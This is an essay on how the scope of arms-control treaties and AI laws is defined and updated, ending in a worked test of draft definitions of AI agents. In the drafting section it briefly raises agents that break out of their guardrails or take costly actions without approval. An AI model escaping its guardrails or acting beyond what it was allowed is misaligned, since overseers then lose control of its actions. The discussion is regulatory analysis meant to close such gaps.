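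The return-to-base test would not have worked for long. Iran's Shahed-136 drone and its Russian version fly well over 1,000 kilometres from a ground launcher and explode on their targets. They meet both the literal definition and the American test, although they are slow and have propellers. By the time Russia began firing them at Ukraine in 2022, the treaty was gone, and the two governments had never agreed on what an armed drone was. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 2 February 2019 over the Russian missile, and the treaty lapsed six months later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

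### Large drones under the Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal arrangement in which 35 countries restrict exports of missiles and related technology. Seven countries founded it in 1987 to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and it now covers delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons too. Its strictest rules apply to Category I, which includes any unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Governments should presume strongly against exporting such systems, whatever their purpose, and may export them only on "rare occasions".

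The founders chose 500 kilograms because it is roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. The limit also covers the Reaper, an armed drone, and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that carries no weapons. The regime does not cover crewed aircraft, so an F-16 fighter is exempt even though it can carry several times as much as a Reaper, whose pilot sits in a ground station. The Shahed carries a warhead of about 50 kilograms, so it belongs in the more lenient Category II.

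The United States first sought the other partners' agreement to change the rules. It submitted a white paper in 2017, and in March 2018 it proposed moving some drones that fly below a set maximum speed into Category II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The proposal included a method for measuring speed and a definition of "cruise missile", so that slow missiles would not benefit. The partners decide by consensus, and they did not reach consensus on the proposal.

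On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would unilaterally treat "a carefully selected subset" of Category I drones, those with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour, as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* explains that the new reading applied to the Reaper and the Global Hawk. President Biden kept the policy.

On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighters such as the F-16 (Gordon (2025), *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*). Saudi Arabia had asked that spring for more than 100 Reaper drones, and the change could allow the sale, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

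New Paradigms Forum's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, which defends the 2020 policy, argues that many drones "technically meet this definition" without posing the nuclear threat that the regime was meant to reduce. This point about unintended coverage is fair. Restraint by one supplier also achieves less when others sell, and press and expert reports name China and the United Arab Emirates, neither a partner in the regime, as exporters of Category I drones. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* treats the 2025 change as modest and argues for more radical reform.

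Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could be used as a precedent for relaxing them for ballistic and cruise missiles, because armies now use many of those with conventional warheads. The 2025 reading is more exposed to this objection than the 2020 one because it compares drones to fighters instead of setting a speed limit that other governments can check and copy. It also ignores the only distinction the founders drew between drones and fighters, which was whether a person was on board.

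Both changes leave the regime's second test in place. The strong presumption against export still applies to any listed item, or any missile, if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends it for nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But that government may lose a sale if it reaches that judgement.

### Five withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention

Governments could apply the MTCR flexibly because it is voluntary and relies on presumptions. The Ottawa Convention gives them much less flexibility. It doesn't allow reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from part of a treaty it joins. Its ban applies in war as well as peace, and its definition covers mines that switch themselves off after four hours as well as those that last for decades. A party that wants anti-personnel mines can seek an amendment, which requires a two-thirds vote at a special conference, or withdraw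 from the treaty.

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal on 27 June 2025, Finland in July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect after six months. According to the mine clearance charity MAG, the Baltic states ceased to be parties on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

The convention requires a departing state to explain its reasons in full. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief for an Estonian think tank, reports that Estonia cited "exceptional circumstances" caused by Russia's war against Ukraine and that the other departing states gave similar explanations. The Baltic states are building a defensive belt up to 50 kilometres deep along their eastern borders and plan to lay anti-personnel mines there only if fighting starts.

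No new kind of mine prompted these decisions. FOI's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a Swedish defence research study of Finland's decision, cites political shifts in the United States and Finland, Finnish demography and economics, and above all a changed view of Russian tactics based on the war in Ukraine. The study also predicts trouble between Finland and Sweden, which plan to fight side by side, because Sweden remains in the convention and interprets it strictly.

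At least 22 parties, the ICRC and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed deep concern about the withdrawals, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Of the departing states, Finland has since made plans to acquire a million mines (Overton, *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress*, 2026). Estonia's parliament lifted its ban on transporting anti-personnel mines across the country in October 2026 (Ukrinform, *В Естонії скасували заборону на перевезення протипіхотних мін*, 2026).

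Mines and explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, and at least 84% of them were civilians, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The withdrawals did not cause those casualties, since the first took effect in the last week of that year.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the ban

Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because under Article 20 a state that is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends stays in the convention until the conflict is over. On 21 July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the convention for the duration of the war, although the convention has no clause on suspension.

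The foreign ministry argued that the present circumstances "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine signed and ratified. Delval and Rogers interpret this as an appeal to a general rule of treaty law, which lets a state withdraw from or suspend a treaty if an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances has radically transformed its obligations. They find the argument hard to sustain because the convention exists to restrain the use of mines in armed conflict, so a war can hardly be an unforeseen circumstance. Article 20 would also mean very little if a state that could not withdraw during a war could suspend the whole treaty instead.

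Several governments filed objections with the UN. *States Parties Affirm*, from Norwegian People's Aid, reports that the parties have since affirmed that the convention does not allow suspension. They have few ways to enforce this view. Another party could try to sue, but it would first have to show that any party may act on a breach that has not harmed it directly.

The clause blocking withdrawal during war may also have hastened the other departures. Delval and Rogers argue that the five states saw Ukraine's position and left while they still lawfully could. The clause kept Ukraine formally bound, at least in the other parties' view, but it gave every other neighbour of Russia a reason to leave before a war began.

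### American landmine policy

The United States never joined the convention, so each president can rewrite its policy. The Stimson Center counts seven official landmine policies since 1996. In June 2022 President Biden banned American use of anti-personnel mines everywhere except the Korean Peninsula, aiming to join the convention eventually. *Issue brief US policy landmines*, from the Quaker lobby group FCNL, reports that his administration sent such mines to Ukraine in late 2024, ending a 32-year pause in exports.

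A memorandum from the Department of War (2025), dated 2 December 2025, reports that President Trump has rescinded the Biden policy. The memorandum orders a review within 90 days and sets rules that apply until the secretary signs a new policy. These rules have no geographic limits and let regional commanders authorise the use of mines in major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances.

The interim policy still rules out "persistent" mines, which it defines as mines that do not have both a self-destruction mechanism and a self-deactivation feature. Every mine, including those laid by hand, must be designed to destroy itself within 30 days. Amended Protocol II has a looser rule for hand-laid mines. But the policy addresses the harm of mines mainly by limiting how long they stay active, so a mine that kills a farmer on its third day still complies if its electronics work.

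A separate paragraph allows the services, "notwithstanding" the rest of the policy, to acquire "advanced area denial systems" that someone can switch on remotely when a threat approaches and switch off afterwards. How the Ottawa definition would treat such a system depends on what sets off the munitions. If an operator fires each one, the system is command-detonated. If the operator only arms the field and a footstep sets them off, the system is victim-activated, and a party to the convention could not use it.

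### Whether the strict definition cost members

The definition probably made it harder for the United States to join the treaty in 1997, but Washington also wanted an exception for Korea and a delay, so a different definition in Article 2 might not have been enough. The argument for a Korean exception has since weakened, because the United States has handed the mines on the border over to South Korean forces. The Stimson Center argues that those mines no longer prevent membership, but the United States still has not joined.

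A looser definition has not attracted more states overall. Amended Protocol II, which uses the "primarily designed" definition and permits self-destructing mines, had 106 parties in July 2023. The Ottawa Convention reached 166 and still has 162 after the five withdrawals and Lebanon's accession in May 2026, according to FSD's *Are landmines illegal?*. The comparison somewhat overstates the ban's appeal, because many of its members had no mines and no hostile neighbour, and so gave up little by joining.

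Military powers such as the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan are parties to the protocol but not to the ban. The convention allows fewer exceptions, which seems to have kept out the states with the largest arsenals, though those states objected to the ban itself as much as to its definition. Joining the protocol may also do little to restrain a state. Russia accepted its restrictions but has used anti-personnel mines extensively in Ukraine.

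For the five states that left, the best argument against the strict definition is that modern mines can self-destruct, including those that planners are considering for the Baltic states. An exception for such mines might have let these governments stay. They remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so they already accept rules of that kind. But this was roughly the exception the United States wanted, and it would have permitted most of what the departing states plan to do, so the treaty would no longer have restrained them much.

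Lithuania's conduct is also evidence against the idea that exceptions keep states in a treaty. In March 2025 it left the Convention on Cluster Munitions, even though that treaty's definition excludes advanced weapons with sensors. All five governments had accepted the Ottawa wording for more than a decade. Their estimate of the chance of a Russian invasion then rose, and it is hard to see how the drafters could have written a definition that would have kept them in despite that.

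### Powers to change the EU AI Act

EU legislators expected the AI Act's definitions to age, and in the 2024 text they let the European Commission update some of them through delegated acts, which are regulations the Commission adopts by itself. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

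One such power concerns the threshold of training compute above which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance when better algorithms or hardware have made it outdated. The Act does not specify a direction, so the Commission could lower the threshold if efficient methods produce powerful models with less compute, or raise it if too many ordinary models exceed it.

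The Commission's power to change the high-risk list is more lopsided, since adding a use is easier than removing one. The Commission may add a use that is at least as risky as those already listed. It may remove one only if that use no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Changes to the Article 6(3) exemptions for minor tasks must not lower the overall level of protection either.

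The Commission can add uses only within the eight areas already on the list, such as employment, education and law enforcement. It could add a new kind of recruitment software, but not the furniture shop's purchasing agent, because buying stock belongs to none of those areas. Adding that agent or changing the definition of an AI system would require a new law.

The European Union passed such a law, Regulation 2026/1744, in 2026, less than two years after the Act entered into force. The EU's official journal published it on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The regulation postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. It also added two prohibited practices to the original eight (*Digital omnibus on AI*) and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement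 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

The amendments therefore weakened one part of the Act and strengthened another. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* also lists "technical and scope clarifications" among the changes. Under the provisional deal in May, AI that only optimises a product's performance would no longer automatically count as high-risk, according to ToolMint's *EU Reaches Provisional Agreement on the "Digital Omnibus"* (2026). Such changes attract less notice than a new deadline but can outlast it, because a narrower definition applies until someone widens it.

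### Yearly advice under SB 53

California gave its administration a weaker role. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to change the law's definitions of frontier models and of its two classes of developer. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes the law as designed to evolve and links the review to concern about scope creep, since more models will cross the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper.

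The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). They will arrive within weeks of Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below the threshold. So the department will have to consider whether the law covers too little, although the review's designers mainly worried that the law would end up covering too much.

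Under SB 53, the department should also favour tests that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute is a simple measure that developers can estimate in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. Outsiders could more easily repeat a test of what a model can do, but nobody can run that test before the model exists. The criteria may therefore lead the department to keep a compute threshold, the kind of measure it is supposed to reconsider.

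Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the recommendations go to the legislature. The legislature does not have to act on them.

### Who holds the power to update

| Rule | Who can change what it covers | What limits the change |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | The two parties together | Either could refuse |
| MTCR | All partners by consensus, or one partner for its own exports | Criticism from other partners |
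| Ottawa Convention | Two-thirds of the parties voting at a special conference | An amendment binds only states that accept it |
| AI Act, compute threshold | The Commission | Parliament or the Council can object |
| AI Act, high-risk list | The Commission, within eight areas | The same, and removals must not lower overall protection |
| SB 53 | The California legislature | The ordinary procedure for passing a law |

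Developers reasonably want stable definitions. Suppose a company plans a six-month training run that will end 20% below the European threshold. If the Commission halves the threshold in the fourth month, the company will finish with a regulated model it did not budget for. A notice period would solve most of this problem, and a developer that trains so close to the threshold can expect some risk. Stockpiles are harder to adjust than training plans, because a state that has spent years destroying mines under one definition cannot cheaply start again under another.

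The greater danger is that the body that can update a definition has its own reasons to narrow it. The United States reinterpreted the MTCR while its manufacturers were losing drone sales to competitors. New York City's consumer agency wrote a rule that let most employers decide that the hiring law did not apply to them. California's privacy agency dropped "facilitate" from its definition after businesses and the governor objected. Such pressure does not always succeed. Europe's data protection authorities gave "solely" a meaning that brought more decisions under the GDPR, and Parliament and the Council restored the AI Act registration duty that the Commission had tried to abolish.

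In the registration case, the Commission needed the agreement of two other institutions. A delegated act takes effect unless one of them objects within a few months, and gathering a majority to object is harder than withholding consent. The rule that removals from the high-risk list must not lower protection partly compensates for this weaker check, because a court can enforce it. The compute threshold has no such rule, so the Commission could raise it to help European developers and describe the change as keeping up with the state of the art.

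The Chemical Weapons Convention has a general definition that is hard to amend and schedules of particular chemicals that are easier to change. A change to the schedules can take effect if no party objects within 90 days. The general definition already banned the use of Novichok chemicals as weapons, so the delay in adding them to the schedules only left them less closely monitored. SB 53 puts its threshold in the definition itself, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations stays outside the frontier rules until the legislature passes a new law.

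## Testing draft definitions of agentic AI

If only a legislature can change a definition, its drafters should test it before it becomes law. Agentic AI is a suitable term to test because no major statute or treaty defines it yet. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory and industry descriptions and found them both too broad and too narrow. For example, the European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report reserve the term for several coordinated agents. This excludes a single agent that can rewrite a live database, although it could do more damage than a group of agents that only exchange messages.

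Osmond and Jego propose their own definition, based on developers' documentation, which describes an agentic system as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". This is also flawed because, read literally, it excludes an agent that breaks out of its guardrails, the kind a regulator would worry about most. South Africa's proposal that an autonomous weapon must "positively identify" its target would have excluded the least reliable weapons in the same way.

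### Scenario testing

The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has developed a method that drafters could adapt. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes fictional military situations in which a commander might use an autonomous weapon. One volume covers a war between two invented states, Alpha and Beta, in 29 scenarios that range from an attack on a convoy to minelaying at sea. Each scenario has fixed facts, a mission, several options for using such a weapon, and variables such as the presence of civilians or the quality of communications. Each variable has a favourable, an adverse and an uncertain version.

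An exercise has eight steps. Participants agree on an aim, choose a setting, set the basic facts and pick one way of using the weapon. They analyse that case, change one or more variables and analyse it again, then compare the results and record their findings. A facilitator keeps the original facts separate from anything the participants add and must not steer them towards an answer.

Persi Paoli and colleagues used the December 2025 draft of the Geneva text and expected its wording to change. They thought the scenarios would remain usable because each starts from a military situation rather than a type of weapon. Test cases for an AI law should likewise describe what the software does without using the draft's own terms. A case that begins "an autonomous agent pays a bill" can't test whether the software meets the draft's definition, because it already calls the software an autonomous agent.

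The compendium is for analysing how the laws of war apply, and it deliberately gives no answers. To test a definition, drafters also need to write down which systems the law should cover before they apply the wording. Otherwise they may see an odd result and persuade themselves that they intended it.

### Three drafts and eight systems

Suppose a legislature is worried about software that takes costly or irreversible actions without approval. Its law would require whoever runs an AI agent to keep a record of the agent's actions, limit what it can spend or delete, and be able to stop it. The three definitions below are illustrations, not proposals from any legislature.

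- Purpose draft: an AI agent is software that uses a generative AI model and that its provider intends for carrying out multi-step tasks with tools.
- Capability draft: an AI agent is an AI system capable of taking consequential actions without a person's approval of each one.
- Effect draft: an AI agent is any automated system that changes money, property, data or legal rights, except for types of system on a list that the regulator may amend. The list starts with spam filters and with trading systems that financial regulators supervise.

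The capability draft borrows the EU AI Act's meaning of "AI system", which depends on inference. The test uses eight systems.

- A script deletes customer accounts every night if nobody has used them for two years.
- A trained spam filter moves suspected junk mail to a separate folder.
- A trading algorithm places thousands of orders a day with a trained model that is not generative.
- A language model produces text and has no connection to any tools.
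- A shop runs the same model in a volunteer's scaffold, which the manual describes as a text-processing library. The shop has connected it to its email and bank account.
- A coding agent asks a programmer before every action.
- The same coding agent runs with approval switched off.
- A group of narrow agents handles a company's bills. One reads invoices, another matches them with orders, and another picks which to pay. An ordinary payment program then sends the money.

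Given its aim, the law should cover the shop's agent, the coding agent without approval and the billing group. It need not cover the script or the trading algorithm. The script could do harm, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did, but a person chose the rule it follows, and anyone can read that rule. The trading algorithm could lose a lot of money, but it already has a regulator.

| System | Intended result | Purpose draft | Capability draft | Effect draft |
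|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled script | Outside | Outside | Outside | Covered: unintended |
| Spam filter | Outside | Outside | Arguable: unintended if covered | Outside, on the list |
| Trading algorithm | Outside | Outside | Covered: unintended | Outside, on the list |
| Language model alone | Outside | Outside | Arguable: unintended if covered | Outside |
| Model in the shop's scaffold | Covered | Outside: loophole | Covered | Covered |
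| Coding agent, every step approved | Outside | Covered: unintended | Covered: unintended | Covered: unintended |
| Coding agent, approval off | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Billing group | Covered | Outside: loophole | Outside: loophole | Payment program only: loophole |

The purpose draft misses the shop's agent because neither the model's developer nor the volunteer presented their product as a tool-using agent. The laser protocol's phrase "specifically designed" similarly lets a manufacturer avoid coverage by describing its product carefully. The purpose draft also covers the coding agent that needs approval for everything it does, because the draft has no test of human involvement. The MTCR has the same fault. It relies on the word "unmanned", and so treats a Reaper drone with a pilot in a ground station much like a missile that nobody steers. The purpose draft gets the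 trading algorithm right only by luck. If the firm switched to a language model, the draft could cover the system even though the risk was the same.

Several of the capability draft's problems come from the words "capable of". The coding agent can act alone once someone switches approval off, so the draft covers it even if nobody ever does. The language model is a harder case. Osmond and Jego point out that even the most advanced model has no agency if it only writes text, while an older, smaller one in a loop with database access has a lot. But if capability includes what a few lines of scaffold could add, the draft covers nearly every language model. It is similarly unclear whether the 2026 Geneva text covers a drone if an update could remove its approval step.

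Whether the capability draft covers the spam filter depends on what "consequential" means, because someone could lose a job if the filter hides the offer. The Geneva text has a similar weakness, since it doesn't say that a weapon's capability to cause loss of life must be significant. The capability draft covers the trading algorithm much as the MTCR's range and payload limits cover unarmed surveillance drones.

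The effect draft covers the script, just as the INF Treaty's list of physical features covered armed drones that its negotiators had not considered. The regulator could exclude scripts, but it would then also have to exclude payroll programs, vending machines and lifts. Real legislatures also write definitions that are too broad. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reviewed 100 definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies, and found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used wording that would treat a sundial as AI.

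All three drafts handle the billing group badly because they apply to one product at a time. The Geneva text avoids this problem with the words "operating together". Without them, lawyers could examine a radar, a server and a drone separately, and the requirement that a weapon identify, select and engage a target would fail in the same way.

Counting errors is a poor way to choose the best draft, because some errors matter more than others. Weitzel suggests that legislators consider when a definition should err towards covering too much or too little. The duties in this imaginary law are fairly light, so missing the shop's agent is worse than making a programmer keep an unnecessary log. If the law banned AI agents, covering something by mistake would be much more serious.

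### One redraft

A better version might combine parts of the capability and effect drafts:

> An AI agent is one or more AI systems that the same person or organisation runs for a common goal and that, with the software they use, choose and carry out actions that spend money, make a contract or permanently change data. It does not matter who supplied the parts. A system is not an AI agent while a person approves each such action before it takes effect. The regulator may exclude a type of system if it publishes evidence that the risk is small or controlled by other law.

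The list of exclusions starts with the same two entries as before. The redraft gives the intended result for all eight systems on the original facts. This is weak evidence, because it is easy to write a definition that fits eight known cases. UNIDIR's method of changing the facts is a harder test.

| System | Changed fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled script | A language model wrote the deletion rule and nobody checked it | Outside: loophole, because the finished script infers nothing |
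| Spam filter | It permanently deletes junk after a month | Outside while it stays on the list |
| Trading algorithm | It also negotiates loans | Unclear, because the exclusion mentions only trading |
| Language model alone | The developer lets it buy things for users | Covered, as intended |
| Model in the shop's scaffold | It asks another company's agent to place an order | Outside for that order: loophole |
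| Coding agent, every step approved | The programmer approves 300 requests in an hour | Outside: loophole |
| Coding agent, approval off | A supervisor can stop it but approves nothing | Covered, as intended |
| Billing group | A bookkeeping firm runs the agents and its client runs the payment program | Outside: loophole, because nobody runs the whole group |

The programmer in the table has 12 seconds for each request. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that people may approve whatever an AI suggests without using their own judgement, like a Spider operator who fires at every alert. The redraft could require the person to have enough time and information to refuse. Even a careful programmer may approve a command to run a file without realising that the file will make forty changes. The exemption would therefore work better if the person had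 to approve the effects of an action as well as the command.

The order through another company's agent is a harder case. Reed and colleagues list the ability to recruit other AI systems among the main features of agentic AI, and note that some of those systems may be untrustworthy. They would keep the main responsibility with the regulated firm that uses the AI, but give developers and integrators a share that reflects their knowledge and control. A clause could cover the shop's order by making whoever runs an agent responsible for every action it requests. Extending the clause to services that people hire would also close the billing loophole, but every client of an automated bookkeeper could then count as the operator of an AI agent.

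The word "goal" is another weakness in the redraft. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover too much or too little, and it should be precise, understandable, practical to apply and flexible enough for new technology. Schuett notes that some definitions of AI replace "intelligence" with "goal", which is also hard to define. A regulator can find a payment in bank records, but two companies might disagree about whether reading invoices and paying them serve the same goal.

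### Limits of the comparison with treaties

Governments mostly interpret treaties for themselves. They have argued about tilt rods on vehicle mines for more than twenty years, and no court has settled the question. A regulator and courts can usually fill the gaps in an AI statute. A case about a refused loan in Germany, for example, led the EU's Court of Justice to clarify what counts as a "decision" under the GDPR. Drafters of AI laws can therefore leave more to interpretation, but only if cases reach a court. Few will if people don't know that software assessed them, which may happen under New York City's hiring law. Vagueness can also invalidate a national law, a risk that rarely applies to treaties. Schuett cites a 1926 ruling in which the US Supreme Court held that a law violates due process if ordinary people must guess its meaning.

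An agent can get a new model, tool or permission overnight, while a mine in a warehouse stays as it was built. Reed and colleagues also describe drift, in which an agent's behaviour shifts as it accumulates interactions. Osmond and Jego object to the idea that agents learn in use, because standard agents run on a model with fixed weights and retrieve stored text from earlier sessions. Both accounts can be right, since the retrieved text becomes part of the model's input and can change what it does. An AI law should therefore treat an agent's memory, tools and permissions as parts of the system, so that a major change in them can trigger a new check.

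Weapons increasingly have the same problem. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, Crootof (2018) observes that legal reviews assume someone will notice and assess any significant change before troops use the altered weapon. For weapons that learn in the field, she suggests short deployments, regular evaluations and resets, or a ban on such learning. A statute could apply similar measures to an agent's memory.

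States can refuse to join a treaty, so negotiators accepted some wording, such as the laser protocol's "specifically designed", to win a government's agreement. A company cannot opt out of a statute where it does business, so a legislature that copies such wording accepts the gap it leaves even though it doesn't need anyone's agreement. In practice the difference is smaller, because companies can lobby, as they did over California's privacy rules, or keep a product out of a market.

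Crootof is generally sceptical of analogies for autonomous weapons. The law controls weapons through their design and capabilities, but it controls soldiers through training and accountability, so choosing either comparison decides many of the legal questions in advance. She also considers child soldiers and animals. Animals are the closest match because they act unpredictably and cannot form criminal intent, but the laws of war barely cover them. She concludes that autonomous weapons need new, supplementary rules, though she cites Charles Dunlap, who argues that strict compliance with the existing laws of war is better than a special regime for every new technology.

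Drafters face a similar choice with AI agents. The law could treat them like products and regulate their design, or like employees and make the employer answer for their conduct. Reed and colleagues think the comparison with employees is inadequate, because agents are less predictable and cannot reliably explain their decisions. Mines are an even poorer comparison for AI agents. The ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons, but Crootof classes a simple landmine as merely automated because it responds to a preset trigger and does not select a target.

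These differences are good reasons not to copy a treaty's rules into an AI law, but they matter less to a comparison of how wording fails. Whether a company sells lasers or chatbots, a purpose test lets it avoid the rules by describing its product as meant for something else. Crootof herself proposed a definition of autonomous weapons in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), because the lack of a coherent one led people to confuse legal, ethical and policy arguments.

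### Laws that do not define AI

Schuett argues that legislators should not use the term AI to set a law's scope, because existing definitions, though flexible, are much too broad and vague. Courts often deal with vague words, but he considers AI an extreme case and argues that leaving the problem to judges does not solve it. He proposes that legislators instead start from a particular risk and define what causes it, which may be a technique, an application or a capability. In one example that suits agents well, an assistant that can buy things poses different risks from one that reminds people of birthdays, so a consumer law could regulate the ability to buy.

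In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) doubt that a right definition of robots or AI exists. They want laws to address behaviour, or "regulate verbs, not nouns". Where a law must distinguish robots from people or other machines, they would have courts decide case by case, using six functional criteria. They warn that California defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might count as one. Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019), a column about their work, cites the federal BOTS Act of 2016 as a better model. The Act bans getting around the controls ticket sellers use to limit purchases, however the buyer's software works.

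Some recent laws and bills support their case. The stated purpose of the Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026) is to define "artificial intelligence". Such a definition cannot be too broad or too narrow until another law attaches a duty to it. The EU wrote the AI Act without defining "agent", and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) calls this a deliberate choice to regulate AI systems rather than particular architectures.

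But rules about behaviour have uncertain boundaries too. Amazon sued Perplexity over an AI agent that browses the web for its users. A federal judge in California found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated a law against computer break-ins, according to Truth on the Market's *WarGames, Shopping Bots, and the Statute Trap*. The judge did not need a definition of an agent to apply the law, but an appeals court then had to consider how a statute written to stop hackers applies to software that shops on a customer's behalf.

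Schuett's approach also needs definitions, and probably more of them, because each technique, application and capability requires its own. He says none of the three alone covers every risky system, so he recommends combining them, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that law enforcement uses and that rely on a particular kind of machine learning. A combined rule is more precise, but each added condition gives a developer another way to fall outside it.

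The best reason to define agents is that some duties have to apply before anything goes wrong. A rule that manufacturers must test brakes has to specify which vehicles it covers, whereas a ban on dangerous driving applies only once somebody drives dangerously. Similarly, a shop needs to know before its agent buys anything whether it must set up spending limits and activity logs. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1106, a 2026 bill to define agentic AI, argues that without such distinctions the state could regulate some tools too much and others too little. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* offers legislators ready-made definitions of robots, but warns that bills based on today's robot shapes will soon be out of date.

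Casey and Lemley accept that some laws will need definitions, but want them to be short-lived and written by regulators, not legislators. Under the redraft above, the regulator can change only the exclusions. If it could rewrite the whole definition, it could more easily close the loophole for agents that recruit other agents, but it could also narrow the law under pressure from the companies it supervises.
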